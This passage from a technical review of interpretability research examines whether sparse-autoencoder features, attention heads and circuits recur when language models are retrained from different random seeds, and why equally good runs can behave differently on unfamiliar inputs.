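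Sager and colleagues tested their explanation of unused neurons on a language model with 30 million parameters. Under Adam with ordinary weight decay, 24% of the units they examined were nearly unused. Balancing the decay for each unit reduced this to 1.3% and improved the model's predictions. With AdamW, a common choice for language models, only 0.9% were nearly unused even before balancing. The explanation therefore carries over to a small language model, but it concerns how many units the model uses, not which algorithm they carry out.

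## Whether features recur across seeds

Researchers have no list of frequencies to look for in a language model, so they often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on its activations to obtain a list of features. But an SAE is also a network with random starting weights. If SAEs trained on a model and on the same model retrained from another seed contain different features, the models themselves may differ, or the SAEs may have divided up similar activations in different ways.

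Whether two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on one model agree is a separate question from whether two models trained from different seeds have the same features. Agreement between SAEs on one model provides a baseline for comparing models. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 40% of their features, a 40% overlap between SAEs trained on two different models is not evidence that the models differ.

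### Two SAEs trained on one model

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed for the SAE's starting weights. They mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ strongest features on each token and set the rest to zero. Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs as follows:

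1. Find the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total cosine similarity between decoder directions.
2. Find the best pairing for encoder directions in the same way.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The 0.7 threshold for counting a feature as shared is a choice, but most features had either a close counterpart or a poor one, with few in between.

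Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight. Largely the same features must therefore go unmatched each time.

Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature and tested how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. Shared features scored higher on average, but the explanation of one unshared feature, which responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 out of 1. That feature and its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. So a researcher who doesn't find a feature in one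 SAE can't conclude that the model lacks it.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, similarly recommends reporting stability across seeds and presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

### Why some features don't recur

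In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. This is less strict than Paulo and Belrose's test, which also compares encoders. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

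Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They responded more often to superficial details such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

One reason a feature may not recur is that several sets of directions can describe the same activations equally well. Suppose some activations lie in a plane, and an SAE can add directions but not subtract them. Three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can then reconstruct every point, using at most two at a time. Three directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees can do this equally well, but each is 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the first set, a cosine of only 0.5.

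Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial activations made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, while features in the plane reappeared about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different SAEs also occupied similar subspaces.

The GPT-2 result is harder to interpret because the subspace is large. The unstable features effectively spanned 59–65% of the available dimensions by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of an arbitrary vector's squared length. Their comparisons of smaller subspaces also showed good agreement and are better evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

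Too little training data is another cause. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. An SAE can therefore learn to reconstruct activations well from far less data than it needs to learn stable features. More data did not eliminate unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, where their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

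### Small dictionaries and the case for consistency

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller dictionaries. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained SAEs with only 15 features on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They averaged the activations over each sentence so that the features would capture kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an earlier result. Across five seeds, 93% of features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the average similarity was 0.89.

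An SAE with 15 features can capture only the main ways in which sentences differ, so there are probably few equally good sets of features for it to learn. This fits the view that networks share broad categories more than details. But all five SAEs used activations from the same model, so the result doesn't show whether a retrained model would reason in the same categories.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that larger dictionaries can be consistent too. They want researchers to report consistency routinely, and propose measuring it by the average cosine over the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ of two dictionaries:

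$$\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their decoder directions. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M scored 0.80. Features that were active often were more consistent, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most frequent group and 0.51 for the rarest.

Song and colleagues' score of 0.80 is an average cosine similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of features that pass a strict test, so the two results don't contradict each other. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency over three runs, so their score shows what careful tuning can achieve.

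| Study | Model | Features per SAE | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 15 | 93% matched |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% average chance of reappearing |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of 0.80 |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | 30% shared |

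Song and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. If every activation is a sum of exactly $k$ features, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly and its encoder recovers the right features, then only one dictionary is possible, apart from the order and scale of its entries. The proof needs a special set of

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples. For 16,384 features with 64 active at a time, that is about $10^{363}$. This number is enough to guarantee a unique dictionary, and SAEs may need far fewer. In a synthetic test with 16 features and three active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine of 0.97 from 50,000 examples, although the formula gives 940,800. Real SAEs also leave some error, however, so the theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle without showing how much to expect in practice.

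SAEs can find the right features and still have low consistency across seeds. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features to represent 80 true ones, the dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. Each SAE had more features than it needed, and different runs used the extra ones differently.

The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than the older ReLU type, which uses a penalty to keep activity low. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The ReLU SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' study had almost no unstable features but explained less of the variance in the activations. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had more rarely active features, which lowered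 their average consistency.

Some researchers object that an SAE can be useful without being consistent. Song and colleagues agree that a single run is fine for exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety need measured stability. Another objection is that circuits matter more than features. They reply that a circuit is hard to verify if its features change between runs. This is a good reply for circuits built from SAE features, but researchers can also describe circuits in terms of attention heads or neurons, which don't depend on an SAE.

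Gerasimov and colleagues tried to make features more stable by pooling those of several SAEs, keeping the ones most likely to reappear and using them as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, and its features were more stable. However, the method tends to discard rare features, which a developer looking for signs of unusual behaviour could need.

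### Whether matching features have the same effect

Two features can have similar directions but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happened when each was removed. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed one feature from a model's activations, separately removed its match from another SAE, and compared the changes $\delta$ and $\delta'$ in the model's output. A pair passed if

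$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\leq 0.25,$$

where the sums run over test images. Only 12% of pairs passed for layer 6 of DINOv2, compared with 41% for layer 11 of SigLIP. For layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% passed with dictionaries of 3,072 features, and 41% with dictionaries twice as large.

A high cosine was not enough. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 failed. Li explains this with a simpler version of the test, which compares what the two features add to the activations at the layer where the SAE operates. The error there is

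$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the two features' activation strengths agree across the images, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If $r=1$ and $c=0.95$, a pair with $\rho=0.95$ has an error of about 0.20 and passes, but one with $\rho=0.8$ has an error of 0.48 and fails. This cheaper test predicted the result of the full one for about 99% of pairs.

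Li also tried to reproduce each feature's effect with a weighted combination of all the features in the other SAE. This rarely worked for features without a close match. The example of the plane shows why two SAEs can share a subspace and still fail this test. For a point at 60 degrees, the first dictionary uses its directions at 0 and 120 degrees, while the second uses only its direction at 60. Rescaling that one active feature cannot reproduce the contribution of the first dictionary's feature at 0 degrees.

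As a control, Li trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. These SAEs still explained 81–89% of the variance in the activations, but none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed the removal test. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features another SAE would find.

### Neurons in separately trained models

In 2015, before SAEs were in use, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues matched individual neurons across separately trained image networks by how strongly their activity correlated. Some neurons had a clear counterpart in another network, while others had none, although groups of them spanned similar subspaces, much like the unstable SAE features in GPT-2.

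In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that neurons in the other models were consistently active on the same inputs. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations.

So few neurons may have matched because a model can spread one feature over many neurons and spread it differently when retrained. A neuron without a match is therefore weak evidence that the feature is missing. Rotation can't explain the mismatch, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which fixes the axes. Researchers have turned to comparing directions in the residual stream, where rotation does matter.

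### A rotation between seeds

McCann proposes that separately trained transformers have the same features in their residual streams, apart from a random rotation. The main evidence is that an SAE trained on one seed of Pythia-70m failed on most layers of the other eight seeds, but reconstructed their activations well after one rotation per layer for each pair of models.

McCann runs the same SAE on both models instead of training a separate one on each, so differences between SAEs can't have caused the result.

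To test whether the rotations were random, McCann measured how far each rotation matrix $R$ was from the identity $I$, which leaves every vector unchanged. In $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation this sum is close to zero, so in 512 dimensions the distance should be about 32. The measured average was 31.99. The angles through which the rotations turned different planes were also spread as they would be for random rotations.

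These tests don't establish that the rotation has no structure at all. Moving every coordinate along by one place, and the last to the front, is not random, but it also gives a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread angles. McCann ruled out this kind of reordering separately. The tests do show that the models' coordinates are not related in simple ways, which is enough to explain why an SAE can't be moved between the models unchanged.

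### Whether the rotation carries features across

The recovery in reconstruction is also weak evidence of shared features, because SAEs in McCann's smaller model scored well even on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that matched the main directions of variation in two models could therefore restore reconstruction even if their features differed. McCann reports the noise control only for the smaller model, so it is unclear how well SAEs in Pythia would score on such noise.

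SAEs trained separately on each seed also had decoder directions far more similar than they would be if the features differed by a random rotation. A shared starting dictionary could explain this, though that is unconfirmed. McCann used 65,536 tokens of text to train and evaluate the Pythia SAEs, or about 16 for each of an SAE's 4,096 features, while Paulo and Belrose trained theirs on 8 billion. With so little data, the decoder directions may hardly have moved from their starting values. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains another team's success in matching features between layers.

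Researchers could check whether the features recur by retraining the SAEs from different starting dictionaries, or by rotating one dictionary before comparing it with the other. If the features recur in rotated form, the rotation should keep the decoder cosines high or raise them. If the SAEs are similar only because they started from the same dictionary, the rotation should lower the cosines to about 0.2, the level expected for unrelated directions.

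The most direct evidence comes from comparing how strongly features are active on the same text. Between seeds of Pythia-70m, the rotation raised the average correlation between these activations from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. Depending on the layer, 15–51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation clearly brings the models closer, but the correlations should be much higher if the models had the same features in rotated form.

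The low correlations may exaggerate how much the models differ. An SAE feature is inactive until its input passes a threshold, so a small error in the rotation can switch it on or off. Researchers could estimate this effect by adding noise as large as the error left by the rotation to one model's activations and measuring how far the correlations fall. Without that test, the correlations show that the rotation restores only part of the features' activity, but not how much the models differ.

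McCann also found that coordinates change during a single training run. An SAE trained on a finished Pythia-70m model ordinarily has an explained variance of about 0.91 at layer 3. Transferring an SAE between the model at 3,000 steps and the finished model at 143,000 steps gave an explained variance of −0.86, which rose to 0.73 after a rotation. This comparison covers one layer of one run, and McCann considers it the least certain part of the work.

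### Weights, components and steering vectors

McCann tried to match the weights themselves in the smaller model, a transformer that tracked matching brackets. The search could reorder heads and neurons, rescale neurons, rotate the space inside each head and rotate the residual stream. The worst-matched weight matrix still had a mean squared difference of 0.26–0.30, far above the target of 0.001, although the models behaved almost identically. Requiring the activations to match as well made the fit worse on both measures.

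McCann takes this to mean that the activations agree up to a rotation while the weights do not. But the search may have missed a better match, as with the permutation methods. It did find a nearly perfect match when McCann compared a model with itself. A harder check would be to shuffle and rotate the copy's weights first.

The models also differed in how much they relied on each component. McCann replaced the output of each of ten components with its average and measured how much the loss rose. Across four pairs of matched models, the effects in the two models correlated at only 0.52–0.69, even though the models shared input and output weights, which should have made agreement easier. However, with ten components, a correlation of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.87, and the search may have paired some heads wrongly.

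McCann tested steering vectors only without the rotation. Vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, made on one Pythia seed, changed the outputs of other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but measured only the size of the change in output probabilities, which can't show that a vector pushed the model in the opposite direction. A random rotation would also leave the vector nearly perpendicular to the intended direction, not opposite to it.

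The experiments don't test whether steering transfers between models once the vectors are rotated. McCann's post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), states that it does, but also lists this improvement among its predictions. The prediction is reasonable, especially for simple properties such as sentiment.

### Learned maps between models

An affine map is more flexible than a rotation because it can also shift points and stretch some directions more than others. In 2025, Alan Chen and colleagues used affine maps to connect the residual streams of language models of different sizes. This technique is related to model stitching, in which researchers use a learned map to join part of one network to part of another. Chen and colleagues used the maps to transfer SAEs between models, and found that starting from a small model's SAE saved computation when training one on a larger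 model.

An SAE that is useful even in a model of another size should be at least as useful in a retrain of the same size. But the SAE still needed further training in the larger model, and a good starting point may not contain the same features. For models 512 dimensions wide, an affine map has 262,656 parameters, about twice as many as a rotation. It could hide larger differences between models, so researchers need to test it on text they didn't use to fit it.

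Transfer is easier between models that share their pretraining, because their coordinates have had less separate training in which to diverge. Connor Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAEs trained on a base model usually work on its chat version after light fine-tuning.

Researchers could separate the effect of retraining the model from that of retraining the SAE by training two SAEs, with different starting dictionaries, on each of two models trained from different seeds. They would fit a map between the models, then apply Li's removal test to pairs of features within each model and between the models, using the map to compare the outputs. If as many pairs passed between the models as within them, the SAEs would account for the disagreement. If fewer passed, either the models' features would differ or the map would be too simple to connect them. Trying both a rotation and an affine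 map would help to tell which.

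## Whether attention heads and circuits recur

Researchers can compare attention heads across models without training a second network or finding a rotation, which are two of the difficulties with comparing SAE features. The rows and columns of an attention pattern refer to the same tokens in every model that reads the same prompt with the same tokenizer, so researchers only have to decide which heads to compare.

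### A stability score for heads

Bali and colleagues trained 26 small transformer designs from scratch, each with multiple random seeds. Every architecture came in an Adam and an AdamW version, which count as separate designs. Twenty-four of the designs had two, four or eight layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, and half of these also had the feed-forward layers that usually follow attention. Each of the 24 had 50 seeds. The other two designs were the Adam and AdamW versions of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 124 million parameters), with five seeds each.

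For each design, they picked one trained model as an anchor and gave it and its retrains the same 100 prompts. Their best-match score for a head $h$ in the anchor, which they call its stability, is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h(p),\,A^{(n)}_j(p)\big),$$

where $A_h(p)$ is the head's pattern on prompt $p$, $A^{(n)}_j(p)$ is the pattern of head $j$ in the same layer of retrain $n$, and $N$ is the number of trained models. Suppose there are two retrains. If the candidate heads in one have average similarities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and those in the other have 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the stability is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.75. Two matches of 0.75 would give the same result, so the score doesn't show whether a head recurs fully in some retrains or partly in all of them.

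In a design with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way through the network. The heads had mostly not moved to other layers. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, scores rose only slightly, and most of the best matches still came from a similar depth.

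They also removed each of the anchor's heads in turn and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more than others in the same layer. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations between stability and importance as small and noisy. Each comes from only 8 to 16 heads, and with eight heads a correlation must be about 0.7 or stronger to be statistically significant. The evidence is therefore the overall trend with depth rather than the result for any one layer.

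This trend matters because a layer's average stability counts every head equally, including heads the model doesn't use. In a small bracket-matching transformer, McCann found two heads whose removal changed the loss by less than 0.0001, although their weights were about as large as those of working heads. Unused heads differed between seeds with almost no effect on behaviour. The removal results suggest that most unstable heads in the later layers are not like this, and that their instability does matter.

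### What else changes the score

Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the fall may be arithmetic. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first row is the same for every head, and short prompts leave little room for heads to differ. For example, compare a head that always attends to the previous token with one that spreads its attention evenly. On a prompt of $n$ tokens, their cosine similarity is

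$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1n}{n}},$$

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. The two heads do equally different things at both lengths.

The score also depends on how concentrated the attention is. Suppose two heads attend over ten positions, and each puts the most weight on a different one. If each head puts 90% of its attention on its top position and spreads the rest evenly, their cosine similarity is 0.03. If each puts only 30% on its top position, it is 0.66.

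This complicates the finding that AdamW makes heads more stable than Adam. The Adam runs had no weight decay and the AdamW runs had a weight decay of 0.1, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of weight decay. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer designs and in all those without feed-forward layers, while perplexity stayed nearly the same. (For GPT-2 small, the learning rate was also twice as high with AdamW, so weight decay may not be the only cause there.)

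Bali and colleagues suggest that weight decay helps by limiting the growth of the weights. In all 18 designs with at least four layers, layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads, with correlations from −0.03 to −0.96. But larger query weights also tend to make attention more concentrated, so weight decay could raise the score by spreading attention out, even if the heads' functions were no more alike. Researchers could check this by testing whether weight decay also raises the similarity of deliberately mismatched heads.

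Kwok and colleagues' contradictory results on weight decay in image networks concern whether copies of one network stay together, so they don't settle whether attention heads recur.

Best-match scores also rise with the number of candidates, which may be why the gap between the most and least stable layers was somewhat smaller with 16 heads per layer than with 8. Taking the best match also favours layers whose heads are all alike, since any head there will have a good match. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers differed most from the others in their layer, so the dip in stability may partly reflect this variety. Each head's best match among the other heads in its own layer would be a useful baseline. If a head resembles one in a retrain more than it resembles any of these, the match is unlikely to come from a pattern the whole layer shares.

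Bali and colleagues also conclude that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, and scores on the two measures aren't directly comparable. McCann's rotation results make the conclusion plausible, but a fair test would apply CKA to the heads' outputs too.

### When heads form and where

Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds each of Pythia-14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. For every head, Trott measured the average share of each token's attention that went to the token just before it in English stories, then tracked the highest value in each model through training.

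In all four sizes, this value began to rise at about step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher values. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, but this is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly. Even models of different sizes averaged 0.95. The shared starting time is better evidence, although the saved checkpoints around that point are about a factor of two apart, so smaller differences would not be visible.

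The heads' positions varied more. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split for heads that help to interpret ambiguous words. The word before "lamb" can show whether it means meat ("marinated lamb") or an animal ("friendly lamb"), so they looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word before it. The head that did this most was in layer 3 in about half of the nine Pythia-14M seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. In either layer, its attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

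The two results may partly describe the same heads, because the clue in these sentences always comes just before the ambiguous word. When Rivière and Trott inserted words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the standard Pythia-14M attended mostly to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". Removing these heads made the model worse at telling meanings apart, but Rivière and Trott tested this only on the standard model. For the other seeds, they measured only attention.

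### Susceptibility maps of four seeds

Instead of matching individual heads, researchers can compare how all of a model's heads together respond to different tokens. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, did this for four seeds of a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward layers. They made small random changes to the trained weights and computed, for each head and each token in its context, the susceptibility

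$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\Delta L,\; \ell - L\big).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the rise in average loss when only that head's weights change, $\ell$ is the loss on the token, and $L$ is the average loss. If $\chi$ is negative, changes to the head that raise the average loss tend to raise the loss on this token even more, which suggests that the head supports the prediction. A positive $\chi$ suggests that the head works against it.

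Each token then has 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues mapped the tokens with UMAP, which tries to keep tokens with similar numbers close together. Renumbering the heads reorders the 16 numbers without changing the distances between tokens, so comparing maps from different seeds doesn't require matching heads.

All four maps had a long, thin body with the same kinds of token in the same regions. Tokens that repeat an earlier sequence lay along one side and word endings along the other. Each map also had what Wang and colleagues call a spacing fin, made up of spaces that follow other spaces.

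The number of heads behind these maps differed across seeds. Earlier work on the same models had found two previous-token heads and two induction heads in seeds 1 and 4, but only one of each in seeds 2 and 3. Unlike a difference in head index, a difference in count is a real difference between the models, although the count depends on how strictly researchers define each type. Each seed had as many previous-token heads as induction heads, which might mean that the two types form in pairs, but four seeds are too few to tell.

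The spacing fin also developed differently across seeds. In seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4, a group of space tokens broke away from the main body during training. Wang and colleagues studied only seed 1 closely and don't know the cause. They note a tension between hoping for universal structure and wanting a method that can detect real differences between seeds.

They compared the maps by eye, and part of the resemblance may be only weak evidence of shared mechanisms. In seed 1, a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation, and it measures how far the heads as a whole support or oppose a token. This could depend mostly on the text, in which case the long body would recur even if the models worked differently. The separation of repeated sequences from word endings is more informative, because in all four seeds it follows a direction that depends strongly on the previous-token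 and induction heads.

### How much circuits vary within one model

To find a circuit, researchers usually score each connection between a model's components by its effect on the output for a set of prompts, then keep the highest-scoring connections. Different sets of prompts can produce different circuits for the same model.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits transfer between variants of a task in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, for instance by adding a third person to a story about two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others by replacing all activity outside the circuit with activity from a different prompt. They counted a circuit as transferring if it preserved the model's behaviour on another variant about as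 well as that variant's own circuit did.

Of the 136 pairs of circuits, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. These totals depend heavily on one task, recalling which object is in which box, because it supplied 101 of the pairs. In the simplest task, continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

Bayat Makou and Niu (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about copying sequences. They found 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using prompts made of common or rare tokens. The circuits' connections differed, but those found with one group of tokens generally worked for the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. This agrees with Rai and colleagues' result for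 repeated sequences, so the two studies' conclusions may differ mainly because they tested different tasks.

Both studies also suggest that shared connections are a poor guide to shared function. In Rai and colleagues' study, circuits that transferred both ways had a median overlap of 0.54, and those that transferred only one way had 0.55. (Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.)

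The choice of method can matter even more than the prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that two scoring methods gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits for two different tasks, both found with one of these methods, had an overlap of 0.56. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated one search on the same model with different subsets of the prompts and three random seeds that affected only the search, and got overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0.

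| What changed, with the model fixed | Overlap between circuits |
|---|---|
| Random seed of the search and subset of prompts | 0.8–1.0 |
| Variant of the task | Median of 0.45–0.55 |
| Scoring method | 0.23 |

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives one reason the circuits researchers find can be unstable. A component's importance varies from input to input even when calculated exactly, and small changes in score can produce different circuits when researchers keep a fixed number of top components.

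Suppose circuits from two seeds overlap by 0.5 after a researcher matches their heads. This is low if the researcher ran the same search on both models, because repeated searches on one model can give 0.8 or more. But if two teams used different scoring methods, 0.5 is higher than they might expect for two circuits found in a single model.

### Whole circuits in several seeds

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter transformer from six seeds on children's stories, inserting a secret code into the text and a request for it later on. All six models learned to recall the code. In one model, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer had no effect.

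Xu reports that the six models used different heads. Some of this difference is only in how the heads are numbered. There are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16, so even identical circuits would almost never have the same head numbers. A more informative result is that one search method worked in every seed. It used a measure based on how varied each head's output was over the course of training, and it found the relevant heads without using the task's answers.

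A circuit's size doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared circuit size in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from each other only in seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". They replaced the activity of a set of heads with activity from a prompt with a different answer, and counted how often the model's output changed to match. Circuit size is the number of heads in the smallest set for which this happens more often than a chosen threshold.

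For each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. With the less strict of two thresholds, each of the five retrains needed two heads and OpenAI's model needed three. OpenAI's model isn't a retrain of the others, so that difference may not come from the seed. With the stricter threshold of 95%, some retrains needed two heads and others needed three, although all the models were at least 98.9% accurate.

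The second result shows a difference between seeds, but the difference could be small. If the best pair of heads succeeds 96% of the time in one model and 94% in another, the models have different circuit sizes even though the pairs work almost equally well. Circuit size can also change within a run. In one language model, it went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, so the difference between two seeds may depend on when their training stops.

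Very small models give clearer examples of different seeds leading to different circuits. An induction circuit needs an earlier head and a later one, and a transformer with one head in each of three layers has three such pairs. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained such a transformer from several thousand seeds on a task that only an induction circuit can solve. The three possible induction circuits competed, and the starting weights influenced which one won. The paper identified the winner as the circuit that gave the lowest loss when kept alone.

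This fits the levels-of-description view, because the function recurs while its position varies. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) likewise reports that its main findings about the parts of an induction circuit held in five seeds. Some timing details varied, such as whether a network took longer to learn a task with 15 labels than one with 10.

Even when a circuit recurs in several seeds, another seed may produce a different one. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) repeated its main experiment with other seeds and found the same circuit, with specialised attention in the second layer. One further seed reached similar accuracy with specialised attention in the first layer instead. Someone who had trained only that seed could not have told from the model's accuracy that its circuit was the exception.

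## Whether equally good runs behave alike on unfamiliar inputs

Two retrained models can use different circuits and still give the same answers on inputs like those they trained on. They may disagree on other inputs, as the two exclusive-or networks in the first section did. Language models can similarly disagree on whole classes of sentences.

### Training data that fit more than one rule

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a task in which two rules agree on every training example. A network reads a string of brackets and answers true or false. Under the counting rule, the answer is true if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point as the string is read from left to right.

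| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Yes |
| `(()))` | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | True | False | No |

A network that is always right on the first two kinds of string could be following either rule, and only its answers on the third kind can show which.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the kind they trained on. They distinguish underspecification, which makes retrains fail in different ways, from the more familiar problem of training data that favour the wrong rule. For example, one image network learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious skin lesions. The marks helped to predict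 the diagnosis in the training data, so every retrain should learn to use them and fail in the same way without them.

D'Amour and colleagues retrained models much like those that companies deploy, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. They then ran stress tests, which each probe one behaviour, for instance by comparing accuracy between groups of people or adding noise to images. Models with similar scores on standard tests differed on the stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Because standard tests can't distinguish between such models, they recommend testing directly for any behaviour that matters.

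### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known case in language processing comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen's *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

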